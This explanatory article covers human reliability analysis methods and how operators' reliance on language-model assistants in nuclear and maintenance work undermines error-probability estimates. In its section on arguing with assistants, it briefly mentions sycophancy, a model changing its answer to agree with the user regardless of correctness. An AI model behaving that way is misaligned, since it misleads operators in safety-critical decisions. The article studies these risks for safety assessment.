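# Human reliability when operators consult language-model assistants in safety-critical work

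## How human error is quantified

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the engineering practice of identifying how people can fail at safety-relevant tasks and estimating how likely each failure is. Nuclear engineers developed most of it for the control rooms of power reactors, and other hazardous industries later adopted it. Its methods assume that an operator reads instruments, hears alarms, follows a written procedure and perhaps gets a recommendation from a computer that chooses among a few fixed values. In the past few years, operators have also begun to ask assistants questions and act on the answers. An assistant here is a language-model system that answers in free text and does not itself act on the plant or the patient. An operator is the person who does the safety-critical task and decides whether to use the advice, such as a clinician, a maintenance technician or someone at the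 controls of a reactor.

Whether anyone can estimate an error probability for work done with a language-model assistant depends on how existing methods handle ordinary work. These methods are easiest to understand through the example of a nuclear control room.

### Human failure events in a risk model

Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, can lead to damage. The model branches wherever a safety function can work or fail. The frequency of any one path is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probabilities of the failures along that path. The model includes failures of equipment such as pumps and valves, but many safety functions also need someone to start, stop or shut something. Leaving out human failures would mean assuming that people always do these tasks successfully.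 Engineers therefore include human failure events (HFEs), each of which is a defined failure of a human action. The human error probability (HEP) is the estimated probability that an HFE occurs when the task is required.

The example throughout is a steam generator tube rupture in a pressurised-water reactor. A plant usually has two to four steam generators. In each one, hot water from the core flows at high pressure through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into this second supply, which is at lower pressure. The crew sees the reactor's pressure and water inventory fall, the water level in one generator climb, and radiation monitors on the steam lines respond. It has to recognise the rupture, decide which generator is leaking, and isolate that generator by shutting its steam and feedwater valves. If the crew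 takes too long, the leaking generator can fill up and release radioactive water into the air outside through its relief valves. An analyst would write the HFE as "crew fails to identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator in the time available".

A hypothetical example shows how much the HEP affects the estimated frequency of core damage. If ruptures happen once in 500 reactor-years, and the equipment standing between a missed isolation and core damage fails one time in a hundred, then an HEP of 0.01 gives the path a frequency of 0.002 x 0.01 x 0.01, or two in ten million per reactor-year. With the same hardware, an HEP of 0.17 gives a frequency of 3.4 in a million, seventeen times as high.

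The crew can make errors of omission or commission. An omission error is failing to do something needed, such as isolating the leaking generator, or doing it too late. A commission error is doing something wrong, such as isolating a healthy generator. Commission errors tend to be worse here, because the plant loses a good source of cooling while the leak continues, and the crew may think the job is done. They are also harder to model. An analyst can list the actions a procedure requires and enter one omission for each, but can't list every wrong action a crew might take. When an operator works with an assistant, omission errors usually arise because the assistant did not mention a needed step, and commission errors because the operator acted on wrong advice.

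### SPAR-H: a base rate and eight multipliers

One of the simplest methods is SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in August 2005 in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*. An analyst fills in a worksheet for each human failure event (HFE). The NRC later added step-by-step guidance for analysts who have detailed information about the plant.

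The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis means working out what is happening and what to do about it, and its nominal HEP is 0.01. Action means carrying out a known step, and its nominal HEP is 0.001. Responding to the tube rupture involves both.

Next the analyst rates eight performance shaping factors (PSFs), conditions that raise or lower the HEP. Each rating has a fixed multiplier, and a nominal rating has a multiplier of 1. For diagnosis with the reactor at power, the other values are these:

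| PSF | Adverse ratings | Favourable ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | inadequate: failure certain; barely adequate: 10 | extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 |
| Stress | extreme: 5; high: 2 | none |
| Complexity | high: 5; moderate: 2 | obvious diagnosis: 0.1 |
| Experience and training | low: 10 | high: 0.5 |
| Procedures | not available: 50; incomplete: 20; available but poor: 5 | symptom-oriented: 0.5 |
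| Ergonomics and interface | missing or misleading: 50; poor: 10 | good: 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | unfit: failure certain; degraded: 5 | none |
| Work processes | poor: 2 | good: 0.8 |

The action worksheet is nearly the same, but low experience has less weight (3 instead of 10) and poor work processes have more (5 instead of 2).

The analyst then multiplies the nominal HEP of 0.01 by the multiplier for each factor. If the crew is under high stress (2), the diagnosis is moderately complex (2), the procedure is available but poor (5) and the other five factors are nominal, the product of the multipliers is 20 and the HEP is 0.01 x 20 = 0.2.

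That figure needs a correction, because three or more of the factors are adverse. Plain multiplication can run past 1, which no probability can do: a missing procedure and a misleading display together would turn 0.01 into 25. With three or more adverse factors the analyst therefore uses

HEP = (N x F) / (N x (F - 1) + 1)

where N is the nominal HEP and F is the product of all eight multipliers. For the tube rupture this is 0.2 / (0.01 x 19 + 1), or 0.2 / 1.19, which is about 0.17. The formula amounts to multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability. Nominal odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99, and 20 out of 119 is again 0.17. However large F becomes, the answer stays below 1. The threshold of three does leave a small oddity. A crew with high stress (2) and a poor interface (10) also has a product of 20, but with only two adverse factors its HEP stays at 0.2.

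If stress is the only adverse factor when the crew shuts the valves, the human error probability (HEP) for that action is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, and the total for the human failure event (HFE) is still about 0.17. Nearly all of the estimated risk comes from working out what has happened, which is also the part of the job where a crew would be most likely to want advice.

Analysts also need to adjust for dependence when several human actions appear on the same path. If two people each miss a fault one time in a hundred, and their errors are independent, both miss it one time in ten thousand. But people in the same control room who look at the same display and share the same idea of what is wrong do not fail independently. SPAR-H has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. At the "high" level, the second person's failure probability, given that the first has failed, is (1 + P) / 2, or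 about 0.5 when P is 0.01. The chance that both miss the fault is then about one in two hundred. An analyst who assumes independence without good reason therefore greatly underestimates the total probability of failure.

### IDHEAS-ECA: five ways for thinking to fail

SPAR-H's split between diagnosis and action is coarse. A crew that never noticed the radiation alarm and a crew that noticed it but blamed the wrong generator have both failed at diagnosis, though the remedies differ. The NRC's newer method divides the work more finely. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, in its current version of October 2022, has five "macrocognitive functions", the broad kinds of mental and practical work that a task can demand:

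- Detection is noticing cues or gathering information. The crew sees the level rising in one generator.
- Understanding is fitting the information together with a mental model of the plant. The crew concludes that a tube has broken, and in which generator.
- Decisionmaking is choosing and adapting a plan. The crew decides to isolate that generator now and not wait for a laboratory sample.
- Action execution is carrying the plan out. Somebody shuts the right valves.
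- Interteam coordination is the joint work of separate teams, for instance when the control room needs a field team to close a valve by hand.

The HFE occurs if any function that a critical task demands fails. The analyst estimates the probability of each of these failures from 20 performance-influencing factors, which are similar to PSFs. Three of them (scenario familiarity, the availability and reliability of information, and task complexity) set a base probability. The other 17 supply weights that raise it. These weights are generally added, whereas SPAR-H multiplies its weights. For example, weights of 2 and 5 raise the base by a factor of 1 + (2 - 1) + (5 - 1) = 6, compared with a factor of 10 in SPAR-H.

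The combination rule appears in the summary of the method's first version, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020). The probability of a cognitive failure, Pc, is the "probabilistic sum" of the separate failures, meaning one minus the probability that none of them happens:

Pc = 1 - (1 - P1)(1 - P2)(1 - P3)...

The analyst separately calculates Pt, the probability that the crew runs out of time even though it does everything right. The time available and the time needed are both uncertain, so each has a distribution, and Pt is the probability that the time needed exceeds the time available. The overall HEP is 1 - (1 - Pc)(1 - Pt).

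Suppose, with invented values, that the failure probabilities for the tube rupture are 0.001 for detection, 0.02 for understanding, 0.005 for decisionmaking and 0.002 for execution, and that no second team is involved. Pc is then about 0.028, and if Pt is 0.01, the overall HEP is about 0.038. With numbers this small, the rule gives almost the same answer as simple addition, so the largest term contributes most of the total. Halving the chance of a misunderstanding would cut the total by about a quarter, while halving the chance of a detection failure would barely change it.

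### ATHEANA: conditions that set people up to fail

Both of these methods begin with a task and adjust a typical failure rate for the conditions. The developers of ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) began with serious accidents, and concluded that capable people had failed because the situation made the wrong action look right. They called this combination of unfavourable plant conditions and negative performance shaping factors an error-forcing context. The method's main report (NRC, 2000) describes a structured search for these contexts and for the "unsafe acts" they can provoke, including errors of commission. An unsafe act is a specific action, such as shutting the valves on generator B when A is leaking. The HFE is the consequence for the plant, in this case a ruptured generator that nobody has isolated.

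The standard example of a commission error comes from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant, but a control-room light suggested that the valve had shut, and the water level instrument in the pressuriser read high. The operators inferred that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, which would have been sensible if they had been right. The NRC recorded in an appendix to the ATHEANA report that, despite numerous symptoms, the operators overlooked for a prolonged period the possibility that the reactor system contained a mix of steam and water.

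The probability of an HFE in this scheme is a sum over contexts. Each term is the probability that the context arises, times the probability of the unsafe act in that context, times the probability that the crew does not notice and correct the mistake. Suppose that in 5% of tube ruptures another fault disguises the leak, that half of all crews then isolate the wrong generator, and that 40% of those never correct the mistake. The product is 0.01, the same as SPAR-H's nominal value for diagnosis, but the failures are concentrated in the disguised ruptures, where 20% of crews fail, while crews are close to faultless in the rest.

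Simulator evidence supports this. In the International HRA Empirical Study, which the NRC summarized in a report, researchers compared the predictions of HRA methods with what licensed crews did in the Halden Reactor Project's simulator in Norway. In two of the scenarios, the same fourteen crews, with the same training, handled a steam generator tube rupture. In the basic version, one crew failed to isolate the ruptured generator within the time limit. In the harder version, a steam line broke at the same time and the usual radiation signals were missing, and seven crews failed.

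ATHEANA is weakest at quantification. In 1999 an advisory committee to the NRC judged the qualitative part to be at an advanced stage but wrote that the quantitative part "still needs significant development". The committee also found the term "error-forcing context" inconsistently used and sometimes misleading. ATHEANA takes its probabilities from panels of experts who judge each context, whereas SPAR-H uses a table of values. In its later user's guide, the NRC presented ATHEANA mainly as a way to find plausible situations in which error is likely, and the method is probably more useful for that than for estimating the probability of error.

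### Where the numbers come from

About fifty HRA methods exist, and their data come from a few kinds of source. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra on the data behind the NRC's newer method, sorts them into operating records and simulator runs from nuclear plants, operating records from other industries, published experiments, and expert judgement. It arranges the results in 27 tables, most of them on the effect of a single factor such as noise, fatigue or poor procedures. Each source has a weakness. Operating records describe real work, but serious errors are rare, and nobody counts successes as carefully as errors. Simulator crews know that something is about to go wrong. Many laboratory experiments use subjects who are not trained operators, and experts asked for a small probability are guessing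 from experience.

Estimates of human error probability (HEP) are highly uncertain. SPAR-H attaches a probability distribution to every HEP, and for a mean of 0.01, the 5th and 95th percentiles are roughly 0.00004 and 0.04, a thousandfold difference. Direct measurement can do little to narrow this range. One failure in fourteen simulator runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.2% to 34%. Showing with the same confidence that an HEP is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. Xing and colleagues wrote that many conventional methods lack a strong data basis and that the uncertainties are at times large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. HEPs are still useful for ranking, since an analyst can see that poor procedures matter more than moderate stress without precise estimates of either effect. Open-ended advice raises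 further doubts about whether an HEP is meaningful.

Another difficulty is that much of the older data comes from control rooms with dials and switches. In *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), a review for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, the consultancy Frazer-Nash noted that safety claims typically rest on methods that predate computer interfaces, and that earlier work had shown such methods can perform poorly for them. It argued that a convincing numerical case would need methods that can identify and address cognitive error, which were not yet fully developed. It recommended that inspectors put more weight on evidence that designers had looked for likely errors and removed them.

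None of the eight performance shaping factors (PSFs) in SPAR-H covers the quality of a machine's advice. The closest factors are procedures and ergonomics in SPAR-H and the reliability of information in IDHEAS-ECA, so some analysts have proposed extensions. The best-studied human failing in this area is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking it oneself. It can lead to a commission error, when a person follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary instrument readings, or to an omission error, when a person does nothing because the system gave no prompt.

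## How a written answer differs from an alarm

Researchers first described automation bias in people using discrete aids, meaning alarms, scores or recommendations that can take only a few fixed values. These aids suit human reliability analysis because a plant can count how often they are right.

### The alarm model

An alarm is meant to detect one event that its designers defined in advance, such as radioactivity in a steam line rising above a set level. The alarm either sounds or stays silent, and the event has either happened or not. The hit rate is the share of events for which the alarm sounds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of occasions without an event on which it sounds anyway. Both rates can be estimated from operating history and periodic tests.

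Suppose a fault is present on 1% of occasions, and an alarm for it has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 occasions, the alarm sounds for 95 of the 100 faults and on 495 of the 9,900 occasions without a fault. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are real. Silence is much more reliable, since there is a fault in only 5 of the 9,410 occasions when the alarm is silent, or about one in 1,900. Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in odds, gives the same result for the alarms. An alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 19, so odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99.

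Designers accept many false alarms because missing a fault is usually worse. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers set thresholds very low to miss few critical events, and that operators who then hear mostly false alarms respond more slowly and less often.

The same two rates show how an operator should combine the alarm with other readings. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, measure the sensitivity of a person or an aid as

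d' = z(hit rate) - z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d' of 0 is guessing, and the alarm above has a d' of about 3.3. If the operator alone has sensitivity d'H and the aid alone has d'A, the best they can do together is roughly the square root of (d'H² + d'A² - 0.3 x d'H x d'A). When both have a d' of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. When the aid has a d' of 2 and the operator 1, the pair reaches only about 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing.

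To reach these ceilings, the operator has to give the alarm the right weight. In the worked example, an ideal operator would need 361 times (19 x 19) as much evidence from the other instruments to declare a fault when the alarm is silent as when it is sounding. In most of the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people adjusted less than they should have. Too much trust does more damage when the aid is poor, because the operator can then do worse than with no aid.

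Real alarm records are less tidy. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* reports 119 alarms from 31 older hospital patients over 328 days of use. The researchers found that 81 were true, but could not calculate how often the device had correctly stayed silent. In control rooms, alarms also come in bursts. EPRI's *Advanced Control Room Alarm System* (2005), a guide from the US electricity industry's research institute, warns that many meaningless alarms during a plant transient can mask the ones that need action. Still, better record-keeping could fill many of these gaps in the data.

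### What free text removes from the model

An operator facing a steam generator tube rupture might ask an assistant why the pressure is falling. The answer could name a ruptured tube, a broken steam line, a stuck valve or a faulty instrument, or it could suggest checks without naming a cause. Signal detection measures can still be used when there are a few extra outputs. *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) uses them to compare alarms with two states and alarms with three. But nobody can list all the events that operators might ask about, or all the answers they might get. An analyst can grade a sample of answers as right or wrong, but the average depends on which questions people asked. If an assistant is right on 95% of routine questions and 60% of questions about disguised faults, its accuracy is 91.5% when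 one question in ten concerns a disguised fault and 77.5% when half of them do. The risk model needs the hit rate for one particular event, which the analyst can't get from the average.

The answer also depends on how the operator words the question. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 people in the United States to choose between pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others a search tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The last pair included a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong. Thirty people asked the model a single question about that pair. Twenty-three got a wrong answer and chose the wrong car, while the other seven got a right answer and chose the right one. Most of the 23 had pasted in the question from the instructions, whereas the seven had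 tended to reword it. Other differences in wording may matter too, since prompts with better organisation and vocabulary tended to get better answers in *Lost in Translation* (2026).

An operator's mistake can get into the question put to an assistant, which complicates reliability analysis. A crew member who already believes that generator B is leaking will probably describe B's readings and ask how to isolate B. Meyer and Kuchar's formula assumes that, for any given state of the plant, the operator's information and the aid's are uncorrelated. With an assistant, the two may be strongly correlated, and analysts cannot tell how strongly from records of the answers alone. This resembles the dependence between crew members that SPAR-H adjusts for. An assistant can also give different answers to the same wording.

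Many written answers are only partly right, so an analyst has to decide what counts as one error before calculating an error rate. An alarm's miss rate doesn't have this problem, since each event counts once. Suppose an assistant lists eight steps for isolating a generator, and each step has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The error rate is 2% if the analyst counts steps, but about 15% if the analyst counts answers with at least one error. Neither figure distinguishes a harmless labeling mistake from naming the wrong valve.

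An alarm's threshold is a number, and engineers can raise or lower it to trade misses against false alarms. An assistant expresses confidence in words such as "probably" or "consistent with", which have no fixed threshold, so an analyst who reads "probably" in a record cannot tell what chance of error it stood for. Wording affects reliance even on a discrete aid. *The message matters*, a study of computer prompts shown beside mammograms, found that people over-relied more on a message that a cancer was "present" than on one that it was "likely". Language models can also change the strength of a claim as they rewrite it. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers had AI systems pass texts about artificial sweeteners from one to another many times. Hedged language became more assertive, and readers rated the final versions 0.5 to 1 point higher than the originals on a seven-point scale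 for credibility and similar qualities, though the effect on what they intended to do was weaker.

Designers can add an alarm-like threshold to a written answer. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured a figure red when GPT-3 had given it a probability of 50% or less. On a task where the model's first answer was often wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red flags alone, and 58% with red for low confidence and green for high. The flags worked partly because the researchers had arranged the task so that the model gave the wrong figures a low probability. A wrong figure with a high probability would have been left unflagged in the red-only version and coloured green in the two-colour version.

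Unlike an alarm, a written answer usually comes with an argument for its conclusion. An operator can check an alarm by looking at the instrument that triggered it, but checking an argument is harder. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that a doctor can easily inspect a region that software has marked on an image, but that checking a diagnosis in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is why AI has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. The argument may also affect what the operator looks at next. If it attributes a rising level in generator B to a leak, the operator may read B's other instruments with that in mind. Meyer and Kuchar assume that an alert leaves the operator's own evidence unchanged. Without that assumption, the analyst cannot use the operator's unaided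 detection rate as the chance of catching the assistant's mistake. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations make wrong advice more persuasive.

Operators can also argue with an assistant. It may change its answer after an objection, sometimes only because of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated view whether or not it is right), while an alarm keeps sounding whatever the crew thinks of it. A six-turn conversation might contain a wrong diagnosis, a correction and a return to the original mistake, and the analyst would have to decide which of these was the advice. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* describes how alarm researchers avoid guessing at people's beliefs by defining compliance and reliance purely by what the user does when an alarm sounds or stays silent. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation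 records show what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. Analysts therefore can't tell from a chat log what share of the advice operators followed, unless someone matches each conversation with the actions on the plant.

Silence is also less informative from an assistant than from an alarm. In the worked example, a silent alarm lowered the chance of a fault from one in 100 to about one in 1,900. An assistant's silence gives the operator no such evidence when nobody has asked it a question. The nearest equivalent of a miss rate would require counting the times when a fault was present and nobody asked the right question, which conversation logs don't record. Omissions within an answer are harder to interpret, because an assistant that doesn't mention a valve may have considered it irrelevant or left it out by mistake.

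*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference paper on nuclear safety review, describes users who treat the lack of a prompt as informative when it may reflect only the limits of what the system can detect. Sánchez reports a small experiment in which ten breast-screening readers examined images with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The size of the effect may not carry over to an assistant, because the experiment tested a discrete aid and the researchers had deliberately enriched the set of cases with errors.

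### Does fluent text raise trust?

*Automation Bias*, a wiki entry on AI advice for plant operators, contrasts an alarm, which either fires or does not, with a language model, which can give an analysis that is detailed, confident and wrong. There is little evidence for the common and plausible worry that people trust language models because the models write so well. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and wrote that the link between fluent, assured language and stronger automation bias was "not tested directly in the studies identified".

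An early experiment found no difference in how much people trusted answers from ChatGPT and from Google. In January 2024, researchers gave 199 US residents three difficult general-knowledge questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*. Each person saw a recommended answer, either from ChatGPT or from the snippet that Google shows above its search results, and won or lost a few cents depending on whether their response was right. After the first question, average trust was 5.04 out of 7 for ChatGPT's text and 4.99 for the snippets. People were not significantly more likely to follow ChatGPT's text on any of the three questions. But with about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in trust of less than about 0.4 points. The snippets were also fluent prose from web pages, so the experiment compared machine prose with human prose, and participants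 did not know which they were reading.

When people do know that an answer came from AI, they may trust it less. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed identical information to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults, telling some that it came from generative AI and others that it came from ordinary search. On average, people who thought it came from AI trusted it less and were less willing to share it, though frequent users trusted it more than others. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people compared how comfortable they were relying on language models and on ordinary search for five health tasks. Of the five, medical question answering was rated lowest for language models.

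Average trust can hide a more important effect, which is on false information. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, presented the same four health texts, two true and two false, to 405 people in Poland as an online article, a ChatGPT reply or a forum post. These were the average credibility ratings, out of 5:

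| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT reply | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The ChatGPT format gave no significant advantage overall, but it roughly halved the gap between readers' responses to true and false advice. In the terms of the alarm model, readers lost sensitivity, meaning they became worse at telling good advice from bad rather than simply more trusting. Forum posts with the same wording did even worse, so fluent prose can't explain the result. The conversational format may explain it, but the formats also differed in other ways, such as the article's photograph and a forum username that suggested health expertise.

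*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar but less consistent effect. In two experiments with 1,222 people in total, the same texts appeared as an encyclopedia page, as a chatbot reply that typed itself out on the screen, or as speech from a voice assistant. Half the texts contained errors. In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate texts with the voice assistant than with the encyclopedia. With the chatbot, they were worse only in the second experiment. Participants found the chatbot's text no easier to process than the encyclopedia's, as expected given the identical wording. But they had a stronger feeling of dealing with an intelligent being when using the chatbot, with average ratings of about 3.6 out of 7, compared with 2.5 for the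 encyclopedia.

*Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a small pilot study of machine translation, tested the effect of fluency by varying it. Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after a clumsy translation, while a smooth but misleading one caused no significant drop compared with a control. This fits the worry about fluent errors, but it comes from an older technology and may only mean that readers could not tell the smooth translation was wrong. Psychologists have also found that ease of reading does not always raise trust. According to *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (2022), people may first look for another reason why something was easy to take in.

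Trust ratings are a poor guide to errors. On the question that GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong in Spatharioti and colleagues' first experiment, 47% of the people using the language model chose correctly, against 93% of those using ordinary search, yet the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* first reported these results in 2023, and current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. But nobody in the study who got a wrong answer asked the model again about the suspect figure. Participants were paid $4 to choose a car and had little reason to check. A control-room crew has more reason to check and more instruments to check with, so its error probability would have to be estimated by observing what crews do when the advice is wrong.

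## Assistants in nuclear plants, process plants and aircraft maintenance

Most US nuclear plants have adopted AI tools, mainly to search documents and prepare paperwork. Assistants that advise a crew while it runs the plant are still prototypes. Their developers have tested what the models write, but no one appears to have published measurements of how often operators make errors when using these assistants.

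### Document search in the US nuclear fleet

In October 2026 the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted. According to long extracts from the report in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), plants want the tools because they have to document that they comply with regulations and record how they respond to every potential problem, however small. Their collections of records are enormous, and the workforce that knows how to find things in them is shrinking.

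The most widely available tool is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026 with several industry groups. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), it started with two assistants. One uses regulations, industry guidance and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The other finds records of past events at plants and answers follow-up questions about them. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors at 12 plants, and other companies in the industry tried both for six months.

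NIVA searches with FERMI, a family of models that Atomic Canyon trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. FERMI matches meanings as well as keywords, so a question about a "stuck" valve might also bring up a report on one that "failed to reposition". A related product, Neutron, works with a single plant's own procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. Atomic Canyon announced its first installation in November 2024, at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that the software there uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The plant's owner hoped to cut the time needed to find a document from hours to seconds.

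The startup Nuclearn has more than 65 US partners by its own count. Its cofounder Jerrold Vincent told IEEE Spectrum that "ChatGPT for nuclear" was not a bad first description of its products, which help staff file paperwork and look up how a plant solved similar problems. Oxford (2025) reported in *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* that the company's language model had solved a long-standing fault with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant. Such pumps are safety equipment that supplies the steam generators with water when the normal supply fails.

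The companies' published claims are mostly about speed and access to knowledge. Atomic Canyon's launch announcement, as World Nuclear News reported it, gave no figures for how often the answers were wrong during the six-month trial or how often staff noticed the errors.

### Inside and outside the control loop

According to IEEE Spectrum, the Nuclearn and NIVA models so far "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, said in an interview that AI would not make decisions about running plants in either the short or the long term, according to a summary in the Chinese news report *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (IT之家, 2026). An assistant that makes no decisions can still contribute to an accident if someone acts on a wrong answer it gives.

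In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye, a researcher at the Halden project in Norway, defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time, and counts the operators as part of it. An assistant that helps a crew diagnose a tube rupture is inside the loop, while one used to plan maintenance or look for lessons in old incident reports is outside it. Users outside the loop are mostly engineers, who have time to check an answer before it affects the plant, and regulators place fewer restrictions on their tools.

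The boundary depends on how people use a tool as well as on its design. Bye points out that someone could connect a system for searching past incidents to one that advises the control room, and that the search system should then meet the requirements for advice inside the loop. Even without that connection, a crew member who asked NIVA about similar events during a tube rupture would be using it inside the loop. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA's purpose as helping plant operators find documents to make better decisions and solve problems, which could cover use inside or outside the loop.

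Some planned products are closer to control-room work. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant and aimed to begin a trial before the end of 2026. Nuclearn is working with GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators for nuclear plants. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* lists "AI-assisted operator decision support" among the features Nuclearn intends to build with simulator data.

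Bye argues that a language model that is right 94% of the time might be good enough for some purposes, but not for nuclear process control, where failure rates need to be around one in a million. People don't meet that standard either. SPAR-H's nominal error probability for diagnosis is one in a hundred, and plants reach much lower accident rates by combining people with automatic protection and spare equipment. Whether an assistant is safe to use inside the loop depends on what the crew does with the wrong answers as well as on the model's accuracy. A crew that followed every answer would be wrong six times in a hundred. If it caught five of every six wrong answers and never rejected a right one, its error rate would fall to one in a hundred, the same as SPAR-H's nominal figure.

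### Maintenance errors that lie dormant

Work outside the control loop can still cause an accident. If a technician reassembles a standby pump incorrectly, the error may go unnoticed until the plant needs the pump, perhaps months later. Human reliability analysts call these latent errors type A failures and model them separately from mistakes a crew makes during an accident.

At Three Mile Island, for example, the emergency pumps started when the normal feedwater supply failed, but a valve was shut on each of the two lines to the steam generators. Someone had probably left both valves shut after a test two days earlier. The crew found the shut valves about eight minutes into the accident.

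A latent error adds more risk the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose technicians service a standby pump once a year, and one service in a hundred leaves it unable to start. If nothing reveals the mistake before the next service, the pump has a 0.01 chance of being unavailable when the plant needs it. A monthly test that reveals the mistake would limit its duration to at most about a twelfth of the year, lowering the chance to about 0.0008.

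Assistants could change this calculation by making errors dependent. If a plant has two such pumps and no test to reveal errors, and the errors are independent, the probability of losing both pumps is 0.0001. But if two technicians ask the same assistant how to reassemble the pumps and get the same wrong clearance, they may disable both. If all the errors arose in this way, the probability of losing both would be 0.01, a hundred times higher. A misprint in a paper manual could have the same effect, but it is easier to find and correct than a wrong answer in a private chat because everyone using the manual sees the same page.

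In June 1990 a cockpit windscreen blew out of a British Airways jet as it climbed, and the captain was sucked halfway through the opening. A maintenance manager had replaced the windscreen the day before, mostly with bolts that were slightly too narrow. The manager had matched them to the old bolts by eye instead of looking up the part number. An assistant might have prevented the accident by making the right number quicker to find, but if it gave a plausible wrong number, it could cause a similar accident and make the choice of bolt look better supported than a match by eye.

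Engineers can check such answers more easily than a control-room crew can, because they have more time. But they may not use that time to check, since saving time is one of the main reasons for buying these tools. An evaluation of a maintenance assistant would need to follow the work to the finished job, because measuring only how quickly technicians found an answer would miss the errors that matter most to the risk model.

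### Prototypes for plant operation

The systems researchers have built for use inside the loop combine a language model with live plant data, simulations or diagnostic software. The published tests mostly concern whether the combination works.

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built for a test rig at Texas A&M University. The rig uses three fluid loops and up to 15.7 kW of electric heating to imitate a reactor's cooling system, and contains no nuclear fuel. A simulation, known as a digital twin, predicts how the rig will respond to a change. Software puts the current sensor readings, the predictions and the operating limits into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers the user's question in text.

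The researchers describe one full scenario, in which the user wants to raise the rig from idle to 1.89 kW of simulated electrical output. GPT-4o recommended gradually withdrawing the control rod from 100% to about 66% insertion, while keeping the heaters below 200°C and the loops below 80°C. The researchers also gave it impossible readings, such as negative flow rates, and report that it flagged them, but they don't say how many cases they tried. They don't report any operators taking part.

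The answer that Lim and colleagues printed gives reason for caution about their conclusion that the assistant could improve operators' decisions. GPT-4o compared the idle rig with the forecast for higher power and blamed the low temperatures on "insufficient heat generation" and "inadequate heat transfer", although an idle rig is supposed to be cold. It described the third loop's temperatures as close to expected when the outlet was at 26.4°C and the forecast was 32.1°C. It also repeated the digital twin's estimate of the heating power, which was 6.6% too high. The researchers say the model recommended 5% steps and 30-second pauses, but the printed answer contains neither.

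These flaws would do little harm on a test rig, and newer models may well avoid them. But in a control room, an operator who read about inadequate heat transfer might look for a fault that did not exist. The overall recommendation was sensible, so a grader who marked the whole answer right or wrong would probably have marked it right.

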